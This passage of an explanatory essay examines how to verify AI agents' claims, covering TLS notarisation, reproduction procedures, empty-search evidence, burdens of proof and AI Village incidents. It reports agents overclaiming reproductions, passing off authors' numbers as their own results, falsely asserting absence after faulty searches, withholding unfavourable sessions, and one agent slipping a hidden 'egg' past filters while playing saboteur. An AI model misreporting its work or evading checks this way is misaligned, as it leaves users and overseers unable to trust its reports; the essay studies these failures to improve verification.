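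These figures come from cloud computers with very fast connections, and the researchers prepared each new connection while the previous call was still running, so a home user would wait longer. The researchers suggest summarising older parts of the conversation to limit the overhead, but this brings back the problem of summaries that lose their sources.

The few extra seconds that notarising takes matter little for a bank transfer or a contract. Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent whose notarised decisions took 5.8 seconds on average. Notarising every page that a research agent opens would be much harder to justify.

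### Trusting the notary

A mediator who witnesses the session knows what the bank sent without having to trust anyone else. But a dispute usually begins after the session has ended, when it's too late to add a witness. The client can instead have a notary witness the session and sign a statement that other people can check later. According to TLSNotary's *Introduction*, this statement contains commitments to the data and to the server's identity, and the client can reveal parts of the data afterwards. With the split key, the notary sees when the session took place and how much data passed through it, but not the content or the website.

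Anyone who relies on the statement has to trust the notary, because a notary and a client who work together can invent an entire session. The landlord should therefore not accept a notary that the tenant runs. TLSNotary suggests requiring signatures from several independent notaries. Suppose there is a 5% chance that any given notary would help the tenant cheat. If the mediator requires two signatures out of three, the tenant needs at least two dishonest notaries, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. This holds only if the notaries are independent, and three notaries on servers owned by the same company are not much better than one.

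Someone who steals a notary's signing key can forge its statements. Grigor and colleagues tried running the notary inside a protected area of a processor, which is meant to keep even the computer's owner from tampering with it. This made a session with 32 exchanges take about 12% longer. This setup shifts some of the trust from the notary's operator to the processor's maker.

TLSNotary's notaries sign with elliptic-curve keys, according to EthSystems' *zk-TLS*. The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 may affect these and many other public-key signatures. The companies have not named the algorithms, but Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from US government advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are affected. The advice does not list shared-key codes such as HMAC.

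### Dating a response

A genuine response can be old. The tenant's agent might present a bank page from March as if it were from May, and Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not protect against this. They suggest two remedies that work in opposite directions.

A trusted timestamp shows that data existed by a certain time. The client sends a hash of the data to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. The data could be much older than the timestamp. To show that a request is recent, the client can include a number from a randomness beacon, a public service that issues unpredictable numbers at regular intervals. If a witnessed request contains the number issued at 10:00 and the proof has a timestamp of 10:05, the session took place within those five minutes.

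If the harness had an ordinary capture timestamped right after the run, weeks before anyone raised a dispute, then nobody forged it in response to that dispute. The timestamp doesn't prove that the response is genuine, because a forgery can be timestamped too.

### Genuine responses that mislead

Even a perfect proof of what the server sent doesn't show that the content is true. The bank's page may list the rent as sent even though the landlord's bank rejected the transfer an hour later. Zhang and colleagues assume an honest server, and Grigor and colleagues assume that outside services work as specified. The mediator should therefore treat the proven response as the bank's claim about the payment and also check the landlord's account.

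The client also chooses what to show. It could reveal the line "900 euros sent" and hide the next one, "cancelled by customer". The mediator can reduce this risk by asking for the whole response, or at least for everything about that payment.

Withholding entire sessions is harder to notice. Suppose an agent wants to prove that a flight costs more than 500 euros, and the airline's website shows such a price on one request in ten. If the agent makes 20 notarised requests and the prices vary independently, the chance of getting at least one high price is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The agent can then present that session with a valid proof and withhold the others. The two sides can prevent this by agreeing on the request and the time in advance. If they did not, the airline's log should list the other requests, provided the airline is willing to release it.

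## Repeating the procedure, and claims that something was not there

If nobody signed or witnessed a response at the time, someone can still repeat the procedure and check the result. How much this proves depends on the kind of event the agent reported.

### Which events come back

A deterministic computation gives the same output whenever the inputs and the software are the same. If one agent reports that the tenant paid 10,800 euros in rent last year and another says 10,350, anyone with the bank statements can settle the disagreement by adding up the payments. Repeating a computation is not always this conclusive. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had agents repeat experiments from machine learning papers. In 76 of 400 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but missed the published number by more than the permitted margin. The researchers could not tell the agents'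 mistakes from the effects of different hardware and random starting values.

Other events vary from run to run. A server may fail only under load, and a language model rarely gives the same answer twice. One repeat without the fault means little, so the investigator has to try several times and calculate how much evidence the failures to reproduce it provide.

If a web page changes, fetching it again shows only what it contains now. When NabaOS fetches a cited page again and the agent's figure isn't there, the agent may have made it up or the website may have changed it. Finding the figure is better evidence, because a page seldom changes to match something an agent invented. Repeating a search through the same service may only return the same stored copy.

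Some events happen once and leave only traces. Sending the landlord a second email shows that the account can send email, not that the agent sent the first one, and repeating a rent payment would cost the tenant 900 euros. The investigator has to look for traces instead, such as the message in the landlord's inbox. If the investigator finds none, the outcome of the dispute depends on how good the search was.

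### What the procedure has to state

Two people can follow "the same" procedure and do different things. To rule this out, the written procedure needs six items:

- **Exact command.** The query as the agent ran it, copied from the run record. "I searched the mailbox for the landlord" could describe a dozen different queries.
- **Inputs.** The files or data the command worked on, ideally with their hashes.
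- **Version.** The version of the program, and of the model if one took part.
- **Account and permissions.** Two accounts can get different results from the same search because one of them can't see certain folders.
- **Time.** When the agent ran the command, with the time zone, and which period the search covered.
- **Expected output.** What should come back, and how far a result may deviate and still count as a match.

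The expected output should be fixed before the repeat, since otherwise either side can declare a near miss a success. Salunkhe and colleagues did this for every paper. In one case, the agent had to reach 79.42% accuracy, within a stated tolerance, on a set of satellite images.

Leaving out a single choice can change the result. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, a study that the Russian technology site iXBT describes in *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026), ran twelve variants of one astronomical analysis on the same data. The estimates ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (a unit of distance), and only one matched the original paper's estimate of about 2.70. That variant depended on a small correction that the paper mentioned but the agents had not recognised as important.

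The procedure is often incomplete. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an agent examine 100 machine learning papers. Authors had released code for 87 of them, but there were only 8 where the agent found code for every result it traced. Faults in agent software are also hard to reproduce. Rahardja, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Agents Fix Agent Issues?*, spent about 500 person-hours and reproduced only 50 of 201 reported faults, partly because models' answers vary and outside services had changed.

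The repeat also has to start in a clean environment. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reproduce experiments from 93 scientific papers and submit a program that does all the work. The researchers then deleted the agent's outputs, set up a fresh copy of the environment, restored only the submitted files, cut the network connection and ran the program. They scored only what this run produced. Without these precautions, a program can print a result left over from an earlier attempt and seem to confirm it. In nine of Salunkhe and colleagues' runs, the agent simply reported a number that came with the authors' files.

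### When a fault does not come back

Suppose an agent reports that a booking website sometimes charges customers twice, and the operator denies it. Assume that a real fault of this kind would appear in 30% of tries, and that without a fault a double charge never occurs. One double charge then proves the agent right. A normal charge occurs in 70% of tries if the fault is real and in all of them if it isn't, so its likelihood ratio is 0.7. If the tries are independent, the ratios multiply:

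odds after n failed repeats = odds before × (1 − r)ⁿ

Here r is the share of tries in which a real fault appears. Five failures multiply the odds by 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, which takes a probability of 50% down to 0.17/1.17, or about 14%. For rarer faults, the same number of failures is worth much less:

| A real fault appears in | After 1 failed repeat | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of tries | 41% | 14% | 0.1% |
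| 5% of tries | 49% | 44% | 26% |
| 1% of tries | 50% | 49% | 45% |

The operator can't dismiss a one-in-a-hundred fault after twenty normal charges, although twenty sounds like a lot.

The hard part is knowing r. Before anyone tries to repeat the fault, it helps to ask the agent that reported it how often it occurred. If the answer is "every time", one failed attempt under the same conditions refutes that claim. If nobody knows, one can average over the possibilities. When 30% and 5% seem equally likely, five failed attempts multiply the odds by 0.47, the average of 0.17 and 0.77. The probability then falls from 50% to 32%, rather than to the 14% it would reach if r were known to be 30%.

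The attempts also have to be independent. Five attempts within a minute from the same computer could all miss a fault that occurs only at night or only for customers abroad, in which case they provide little more evidence than one attempt.

A rate of failed repeats establishes little by itself, as a week in the AI Village shows. The Village is a project where models from several companies each have a computer and share a group chat. In 2025, the agents were supposed to hold a debating tournament but spent much of the week documenting supposed bugs in their platform. An organiser had told them that nearly all their earlier "bugs" had been misclicks or misunderstandings. AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges* quotes one of the agents, Claude Opus 4.1, as reporting that 48% of the tested bugs could not be reproduced. The page is a summary by another model,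 Claude Sonnet 4.5, and carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. The 48% is an agent's own count, and it can't be put into the formula because the page doesn't give the number of bugs or how often the agents tried each one.

Claude Opus 4.1 took the figure as strong support for the organiser's view. It is some support, but a real intermittent bug may also fail to come back. The other 52% aren't necessarily real bugs either, because an agent that misclicks once may misclick again in the same place. Tekofsky, a human author, reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product for sale because it kept clicking the wrong thing. It recorded these failures in its memory as system faults, so it expected the next one to be a fault too. Because an agent can reliably reproduce its own mistake in this way, someone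 else should repeat the procedure, preferably by a different route, such as a direct command instead of a mouse click.

### How often agents can repeat a result

People increasingly have another agent repeat a procedure. Most measurements of how well this works come from published science, where the expected result is known. The papers in Wu and colleagues' test came from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) and *ReplicationBench* (2025), which covers astrophysics, are similar tests with older models. The table gives the best agent's result in each test.

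| Test | What the agents had to repeat | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Machine learning result, with code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | The same, without the trained model | 27% |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | The same, without code | 15% |
| Wu and colleagues | Key experiment from a scientific paper | 14% |
| *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* | Claim from materials science | 53% |
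| *ReplicationBench* | Result from astrophysics | Just above 20% |

The tests define success differently, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Wu and colleagues required more than 90% of the available points for success, and their best agent, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 59%. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the strongest models would probably have done better than those tested. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code and Codex could reproduce a large share of findings given the original data and code.

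At these rates, a failed repeat by an agent is weak evidence against the original result. Suppose a published result has a 90% chance of being sound, an unsound one never reproduces, and the agent manages to repeat 15% of sound results, as in the test without code. By the formula for failed repeats, a failure then lowers the probability that the result is sound only from 90% to 88%. If the agent can repeat 41% of sound results, a failure lowers it to 84%. Salunkhe and colleagues mention a human effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without the authors' code, and at that rate a failure would lower it to 77%. These calculations somewhat understate how strongly a failure counts against a result, because some of the papers in the tests may have been unsound.

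An agent's claim of success also needs checking. In Salunkhe and colleagues' test, the agents claimed 128 reproductions, but a separate model that examined the logs and outputs confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, of which at most 10 were correct, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed. Alizadeh and colleagues found that subtle wording in the prompt could nudge agents to look for analyses that confirm a hypothesis, so it is best not to tell the second agent what result each side expects.

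Two competent repeats can still disagree. In the summer of 2026, participants had their coding agents try to reproduce papers from another machine learning conference, then published the results for an automated judge to assess (Hugging Face, *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, 2026). Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* counts 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge accepted at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242. Some of the supposed refutations turned out to be wrong on review.

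A reply to a post by ProCreations, second on the leaderboard, explains one such conflict. A mathematical claim covered values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested 2/3 and found that the claim failed there. Another participant's agent tested 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5, where the claim held, and attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge marked the claim as falsified in one logbook and verified in the other, and each verdict fitted the evidence in that logbook. The two agents had used different inputs, so the way to settle the conflict is to compare their procedures before their results.

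Different procedures don't always lead to different answers, though. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) examined twenty independent runs of Claude Code and Codex on data about immigration and support for social policy that 73 human teams had already analysed. The agents' methods varied widely, but their conclusions broadly agreed with those of the human teams.

### When a search finds nothing

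"The letting agency has not written" is also the result of a procedure, and the same formula applies. Let d be the probability that the search would find the thing if it exists. If it exists, the search comes back empty with probability 1 − d, and if it doesn't, the search always comes back empty, so:

odds that it exists after an empty search = odds before × (1 − d)

Suppose the probability that the agency's email exists is 50%, and a search finds nothing. If the search would find an existing email 95% of the time (d = 0.95), the probability falls to about 5%. If it would find one only half the time (d = 0.5), the probability falls to 33%. A search in the wrong place has no chance of finding the email (d = 0), so the probability stays at 50% however confidently the agent reports the result.

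The blog post *“Not found” is not “does not exist”* describes such a search. A user asked an agent to verify that an event had taken place, and the agent searched a chat workspace. It entered a person's display name, with spaces, in a field that expected an ID. The service returned an empty list instead of an error, and the agent wrongly told the user that the event had never happened. The agent also hadn't opened a separate file containing the output of another search, which had returned too much text to show directly.

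Many services respond to a wrong search term as if the search had simply found nothing. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes one that accepts "full_time" and "contract" as job types but answers "internship" and "freelance" with zero results and a success code. An agent could easily conclude that nobody is offering internships. How a service states its rules seems to matter a lot. Across four services, 19 of 32 altered requests failed silently when the rule was stated only in prose, but none of 109 did when software could check the rule.

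A search can also work properly but cover too little. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports as "the records". If the record being sought is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, d is 0.1, and an empty result lowers a 50% probability that the record exists to only 47%. In Shapira and colleagues' test, an agent first found six emails and later found eighteen, so d was at most a third on its first attempt.

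Some sources can't contain what an agent is looking for. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" hours after the United States had captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The chatbot was presumably relying on its training data, which ended long before the raid.

*Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) gives a rough idea of d for literature searches. Agents looking for a particular paper answered correctly in 17.8% of 540 questions with raw queries and in 24.6% with keywords. If we take 24.6% as d, an agent's report that no such paper exists lowers the probability that it exists from 50% to 43%. With raw queries, the most common problem was that the paper never appeared in the results (61.7% of questions). With keywords, it usually did appear, but in 51.3% of questions the agent never opened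 it and answered wrongly. An investigator with the run record can therefore often find the missing item by checking the search results the agent received.

Searching again helps only if the new search could succeed where the old one failed. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a purchasing agent looking for a product specification in earlier orders. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the specification is there, and that if it is, each search independently has a 30% chance of finding it. The first search then has a 15% chance of succeeding. After five empty searches, the sixth has only about a 4% chance, so it probably makes sense to ask a person. Repeating the malformed chat query, however, would not have improved the chance of finding anything.

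### Making an empty search count

The most useful remedy is a control search, in which the agent searches for something known to exist and checks that it turns up. The control has to use the part of the query that might be broken. The agent in the chat workspace ran a control that worked, but the control left out the field with the malformed name, so it could not reveal the fault.

The blog post uses an example with four records to show how to check an empty search result. A search for "alpha" in channel CH01 on 3 January returns nothing. The control search keeps the channel and date but changes the word to "beta", which is known to occur in a record from that channel and day. This search returns the record, so the filters work and the first result was correctly empty.

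We can calculate what such a control adds. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the search filter is broken and the search finds nothing. If the filter works, the search would find the email 90% of the time. Without a control, d is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and an empty search lowers the probability that the email exists from 50% to 22%. If a control shows that the filter works, d rises to 0.9 and the probability falls to 9%. The control doesn't show that the agent searched the right mailbox, or that the missing email uses the words the agent searched for.

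The second remedy, a statement of coverage, deals with that problem. Instead of "the agency has not written", the tenant's agent could report that it listed every message received in this account between 1 and 31 May, including archived mail and spam, that the list was complete, and that none came from the agency's domain. The tenant may then remember that the agency has always written to the flatmate's address.

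In the text-based household simulation of *Knowing When to Yield* (2026), an agent may conclude that an object is not in a container only if it has inspected the container and received a complete list of contents that does not include the object. It may not infer that the object is absent from anywhere else. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) applies a similar rule to documents. The evidence has to be complete for exactly the person, period and collection in the question, and otherwise the right answer is "unknown". In *The Best Lack All Conviction*, one AI Village agent could not find a blog comment that another had reported answering. In a dispute like this, a claim that the comment was not there would have to name the posts searched.

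Sometimes the places to search are known in advance. *GroundEval* (2026) tests agents with questions such as whether anyone wrote a review after a certain incident at a company. An agent that correctly answers "no" passes only if it also looked in the systems where the review would be. In a dispute, this means both sides should agree on the list of places before anyone searches them.

Even a complete search shows only that something was absent when the search was run. An inventory had marked two of the blogger's unpublished drafts for deletion as copies of published articles. Neither appeared in a full listing of 454 published posts, so neither was online at that moment. But according to one draft, it had once gone online by accident, so the listing could not show that nobody had ever read it.

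Agents also need permission to leave a question open. Dip and colleagues gave agents a plain warning whenever a consistency check showed that a search result was unreliable. Many agents mentioned the warning and still gave a number, and 70.1% of their answers after a warning were wrong. When a short addition to the prompt allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the share fell to 18.2%.

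## Who has to prove what, and how strongly

An agent is often right to answer "cannot be determined", but the people who rely on it may still have to act. A mediator has to decide whether the tenant owes 900 euros, and a booking website has to either refund its customer or refuse. If the checks don't settle the question, a rule has to determine who loses. Courts have dealt with this problem for centuries, and much of their vocabulary also applies to agents.

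### The parts of a burden of proof

The term "burden of proof" covers several duties, which Prakken and Sartor separate in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*. The burden of production is the duty to offer some evidence for a claim. A party that offers none loses the point at once, but very little evidence is enough to avoid this. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the claim falls short after all the evidence is in. The standard of proof is how strongly the claim must be proved. In civil cases a claim usually has to be more probable than not, and in criminal cases the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

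*Burdens of proof and presumptions* (Prakken and Sartor, 2018) offers a quick test for each burden. The burden of production falls on whoever would lose if nobody provided any evidence for the claim, and the burden of persuasion falls on whoever would lose if the evidence were balanced. Losing here means only that the claim remains unproven, so the decision-maker doesn't have to believe that it is false.

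One dispute can involve several burdens of proof. Someone who sues over a contract has to prove that there was an offer and that the defendant accepted it. If the defendant replies that she was insane when she accepted, she has to prove it, and she loses the point if the evidence is evenly balanced. In criminal law, a person accused of murder who claims self-defence only has to offer some evidence of it, and the prosecution then has to persuade the court that it was not self-defence. This is a good model for accusations against agents. The accused agent would have to point to some evidence of an innocent cause, such as a crash, and the accuser would have to rule it out.

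A presumption is a claim that counts as true until the other party produces evidence against it. In *The Speech Act of Presumption* (1993), the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton placed it between an assertion, which the speaker has to defend, and an assumption, which nobody has to defend.

*A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) describes a model in which a burden of proof both filters the moves in a dialogue and determines who has won when the dialogue ends. Software that coordinates several agents could use burdens of proof in both ways. It could reject the message "all tests passed" unless the message cites a receipt, and it could treat a claim as unproven if the evidence has not arrived by the deadline.

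### How a burden moves between two agents

Suppose the landlord's agent claims that the tenant accepted the new rent of 950 euros by email, and the tenant's agent denies it. The landlord's side has the burden of persuasion because it is using this claim to ask for more money. The mediator starts from even odds and accepts the claim only if its probability reaches 80%. The likelihood ratios in this table are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent.

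| Move | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability | Who would lose if the dispute ended here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord's agent makes the claim without evidence | – | 1 to 1 | 50% | Landlord |
| It shows the email in its run record | 6 | 6 to 1 | 86% | Tenant |
| The tenant's agent shows a full list of sent mail without that email | 1/3 | 2 to 1 | 67% | Landlord |
| The landlord's agent obtains the mail provider's delivery log | 10 | 20 to 1 | 95% | Tenant |

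The last column shows what Prakken and Sartor call the tactical burden, which nobody assigns. Each side works out from the evidence so far whether it would lose if it stayed silent, and the answer can change any number of times. The burden of persuasion stays with the landlord throughout. The burden of production doesn't move either, because the landlord's agent met it for good by showing the email.

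After the third move, the mediator thinks the tenant probably did accept, but the landlord would still lose. The tenant's agent only has to keep the probability below 80%, not prove that there was no email.

Now suppose the tenant's agent admits that the tenant sent the email but says the landlord used trickery to get it. Trickery is an exception to the rule that an acceptance is binding, and in civil disputes the party that raises an exception normally has to prove it. If the agent instead suggested that someone had forged the email, it would be challenging only the everyday assumption that an email comes from the address it names. On Prakken and Sartor's account, the agent would have to raise enough doubt about that assumption but wouldn't have to prove the forgery.

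### How probable is probable enough

The mediator's 80% should depend on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, A the cost of accepting it if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting the claim then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × R. Accepting is cheaper if

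(1 − p) × A < p × R

Adding p × A to both sides gives A < p × (A + R), and therefore

p > A / (A + R)

Suppose an agent reports that an invoice is genuine. If paying a forged invoice would cost 9 and delaying a genuine one would cost 1, the threshold for accepting the report is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%.

In odds, the threshold is A to R, here 9 to 1, which makes it easy to calculate how much more evidence a claim needs. A claim with a probability of 60% has odds of 1.5 to 1, so reaching the threshold takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9/1.5 = 6. A claim that starts at 10% needs a ratio of 81. An agent's own assurance usually won't be enough. In the test by Smyth and colleagues, a review report with no admitted gaps had a ratio of only about 1.24, which would raise 60% to 65%.

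If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which matches the civil standard. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, though courts don't define reasonable doubt by a number.

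How probable a claim must be depends on the decision it is used for. A 70% probability that the letting agency has written may be enough to justify a reminder to check the mailbox, but far too low to justify sending the agency money.

Often a third option is to check further. Suppose that in the invoice example a phone call to the supplier costs 0.3 and settles the question. Accepting without the call costs more than 0.3 on average if p is below about 97%, and rejecting without it costs more than 0.3 on average if p is above 30%, so it is best to call when p is between the two. When checking costs little, few cases therefore depend on who has the burden of proof.

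Prakken and Sartor point out that the formula often gives no more than a rough guide, because reliable numbers are usually unavailable in matters of evidence. The costs may also fall on different people. The operator of a booking website saves money by rejecting true complaints, and its customers pay for the mistake, so the operator shouldn't set the threshold alone.

### Whoever asserts must prove

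The threshold determines how strong the evidence has to be, but not who has to find it. The Roman jurist Paulus put the burden on the person who asserts something, not the person who denies it. This suits agents because an agent can produce fifty claims in a minute, and a person may need an hour to refute one. The agent that made a claim should also be able to identify the tool output behind it, so it can usually cite the evidence easily. Without such a rule, a team of agents would have to work with every invented claim until somebody disproved it.

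But a denial such as "the agency has not written" is often an assertion too. If one agent says that an email exists, another says that it doesn't, and neither can prove its claim, the rule doesn't determine who loses. The rule can also put the burden of proof on someone who can't reach the evidence, like a customer who notices a double charge but can't see the website's payment log.

*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) describes a controversy over how far legal burdens apply outside court. It also ties burden of proof closely to the argument from ignorance, the fallacy of treating a claim as false because nobody has proved it. A trial has to end with a winner, but two agents that disagree about an email can usually record the point as open and check again later. They need a burden of persuasion only when a decision can't wait.

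### Whoever controls the record must prove

The customer's problem is a reason to put the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence. A website's operator can open its payment log in seconds. If the customer had to prove the double charge, the operator would gain by keeping poor logs or deleting them. Counting gaps in the log against the operator gives it a reason to keep good records and to pay for a second writer before any dispute begins.

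American law contains milder versions of this idea. The *Federal Rules of Evidence*, which govern evidence in federal trials, normally require a party to produce an original document to prove what it said. Under Rule 1004(c), a party can use other evidence if the opponent had the original, knew it would matter at the trial and failed to produce it. Under Rule 612(c), if a prosecution witness has refreshed their memory from a document and the prosecution won't hand it over as ordered, the court must strike the testimony or declare a mistrial. The law firm Steptoe points out that, in a lawsuit, a company has to hand over its AI agents' written notes on the same terms as any other record.

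How much a gap in the records proves depends on how often such gaps occur anyway. Suppose the payment log for the relevant hour is missing. If such logs are missing in 20% of cases where the website did charge twice and in 5% of cases where it didn't, the gap has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability of a double charge from 50% to 80%. But SWE-agent's records omitted 9% of the model's tool calls in one set of runs because of how the harness handles malformed replies. If a gap of that kind is equally likely whichever side is right, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it doesn't change the probability.

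A strict version of the rule would therefore punish operators for ordinary faults, and for deleting personal data when they should. It would also encourage them to record everything their users do. Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is narrower. It lets a court presume that lost electronic data were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them. Requiring intent protects honest operators, but some dishonest ones will escape because intent is hard to prove. For agents, it would make sense to ask first whether the operator knew it had to keep the record, and whether similar gaps appear in undisputed runs.

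### A report stands until there is reason to doubt it

An agent that demanded proof for every line it read would never finish a task, so there is a case for accepting reports by default. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether people may do the same with each other's reports.

David Hume held in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that we have reason to believe witnesses only because we have found that their reports usually match the facts. On this view, trust in testimony is an ordinary inference from experience, and it should be weaker where witnesses have been less reliable or the reported event is very unlikely.

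Thomas Reid disagreed in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). He thought people have a natural tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe what others tell them. He argued that if belief in testimony came from experience, it would be weakest in children and grow with age. But children believe almost anything, and experience teaches them to be more careful.

In *Testimony* (1992), C. A. J. Coady argued that neither personal experience nor the experience of humanity can support Hume's position. Each person's own experience is far too small to justify trusting what others tell us. Most people, for example, have never checked for themselves that blood circulates. We know of humanity's experience almost entirely through other people's reports, so relying on it is circular. Coady also imagined a community of Martians whose reports bear no relation to the facts. A visitor could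 never work out what their words meant, so Coady concluded that a practice of reporting can exist only if many of the reports are true.

These arguments support default trust between people better than default trust in agents. Reid relied on a human tendency to tell the truth, and we can't assume that training gives a model the same tendency. Coady's Martian example doesn't support trust in agents much either, because we understand an agent's sentences through the meanings people gave the words, and we would understand them just as well if most of its reports were false.

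Hume's demand for a track record is also easier to meet for agents than for people. Researchers can compare hundreds of reports with run records, and when they have, they have often found high error rates. Most users know these rates only from other people's reports, as Coady could object, but a user who distrusts the researchers can check a sample of the reports against the run records, which nobody can do with a neighbour's memory.

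Still, Hume's position allows trusting a claim without checking it when the track record is good enough for the decision at hand. A figure that an agent copied from an email may deserve that trust, but a report that "all tests passed" or "there is no such file" probably does not.

A workable arrangement for agents combines parts of all three rules. People and other agents can rely on an ordinary report as long as little depends on it. Once someone gives a specific reason for doubt, the agent that made the claim must point to the tool output, and whoever holds the record must release it. If the question is still open when a decision is due, the party that wants to act on the claim loses unless the probability that the claim is true exceeds the threshold for that action.

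### The comment on the other blog

A dispute in the AI Village shows what can happen when nobody keeps track of these burdens. In November 2025, each agent there had a blog. On the evening of 26 November, a human blogger commented on a post by Claude Opus 4.5 to ask whether its training to follow instructions made it too gullible. Opus answered the next morning.

At 10:29, Opus mentioned the comment in the group chat. Having made the claim, Opus would have had to support it if anyone had asked, and a link would have been enough. Nobody asked, and it was reasonable to let the report stand.

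At 10:41, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that the comment was on its own blog and that it would reply. This was a new claim, and it was false. Sonnet had the burden of producing evidence, such as a link, but again nobody asked for any.

At 10:54, Sonnet reported that it had searched all four of its published posts and found no such comment. It called the comment "non-existent" and counted it as the day's fourth false report of a completed task. Sonnet had to support its claim that the comment did not exist, but it had searched the wrong blog, so the empty result was no evidence. Sonnet's own message quoted Opus as saying that the comment was on the "YAML Post", which was one of Opus's posts. Sonnet had given no reason for doubt, so the tactical burden should not have moved to Opus.

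Opus accepted the burden of proof anyway. At 10:57, it told the others that it might have hallucinated its reply. A minute later, it noticed that the comment would have been on its own post, not Sonnet's. This fully answered Sonnet's objection, and Opus could have stopped after saying so.

Looking was still sensible, because it took almost no effort and Opus had no memory of the reply beyond its context and its notes. But Opus misread the page. There was a "1" next to the comment icon, and clicking the icon opened an empty form for a new comment, which Opus took as proof that it had never replied. The form would have been empty whether or not Opus had replied, so its likelihood ratio was 1, while the "1" next to the icon was, if anything, evidence that it had replied. Opus now had the burden of proving its own claim that it had never replied, and it had not done so.

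Opus then posted a second reply. When it checked that reply, it found both replies on the post's main page. This was direct evidence for its original claim and should have settled the question. Instead, Opus published a blog post about gullibility in which it repeated that it had hallucinated the first reply, even though it mentioned in the same post that an earlier reply existed. A reader pointed out the mistake in a comment, and at 12:01 Opus told the other agents that it had not hallucinated, after doubting or denying a true claim for about an hour.

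Under the threshold formula, Opus's two actions required different amounts of evidence. Even weak evidence that it had never replied could justify replying again, since a mistake would add just one superfluous comment. Publishing a confession to many readers required much stronger evidence. Repeating an action can also do more harm than that extra comment would. If Opus had been paying rent instead of commenting, doing it twice would have cost 900 euros.

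### An egg in the white space

*Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes another AI Village project, in which twelve agents developed a role-playing game together. Each morning, every agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a 1 was a saboteur for the day. Saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into the game. The others could call up to four meetings a day and vote out a suspect, who might be innocent.

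On the first day, technical problems kept GPT-5 quiet, and the others became suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 examined the spaces and line breaks in a script by GPT-5 and announced that they formed the pattern "EGG". Every other agent agreed, and they voted GPT-5 out unanimously. GPT-5 apologised, though it was never a saboteur.

The accusers should have had the burden of persuasion. With a six-sided die, an agent has a one in six chance of being a saboteur, or odds of 1 to 5. Even if voting out an innocent agent is no worse than leaving a saboteur in the game, voting an agent out requires evidence with a likelihood ratio above 5. If voting out an innocent agent is nine times worse, the ratio has to exceed 45.

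DeepSeek's evidence fell far short of that. The agents rolled again every morning, so GPT-5's silence on the first day was no evidence about its role on the second. GPT-5's technical problems were also an innocent explanation for its silence, and under the criminal-law model the accusers would have had to rule them out. Someone who tries enough ways of reading white space will find "EGG" in almost any script, whoever wrote it, so the likelihood ratio for that pattern is close to 1. DeepSeek could have tested this by applying the same method to its own code.

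Looking for hidden eggs was reasonable. Claude Opus 4.6 got one past the text filters as a picture, and the agents correctly caught four other saboteurs. Some of the evidence in those cases was much better. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 announced its plan in the group chat.

GPT-5's apology may have looked like a confession, as Opus's blog post about its hallucination did. Courts give some weight to statements that hurt the speaker. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a court hear such a statement from an absent person when a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. This reasoning is weak for agents because they often apologise when another agent or a user accuses them, whether or not they did anything wrong, so their confessions need checking against the record as much as their denials do.

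### How American courts sort the same claims

The Federal Rules of Evidence draw much the same distinctions between claims, though they do so for human witnesses.

| Kind of claim | Main rules | What the party offering it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 602 | The witness has personal knowledge of the matter |
| Inference | 701, 702 | An ordinary witness's opinion rests on what they perceived; an expert's rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods |
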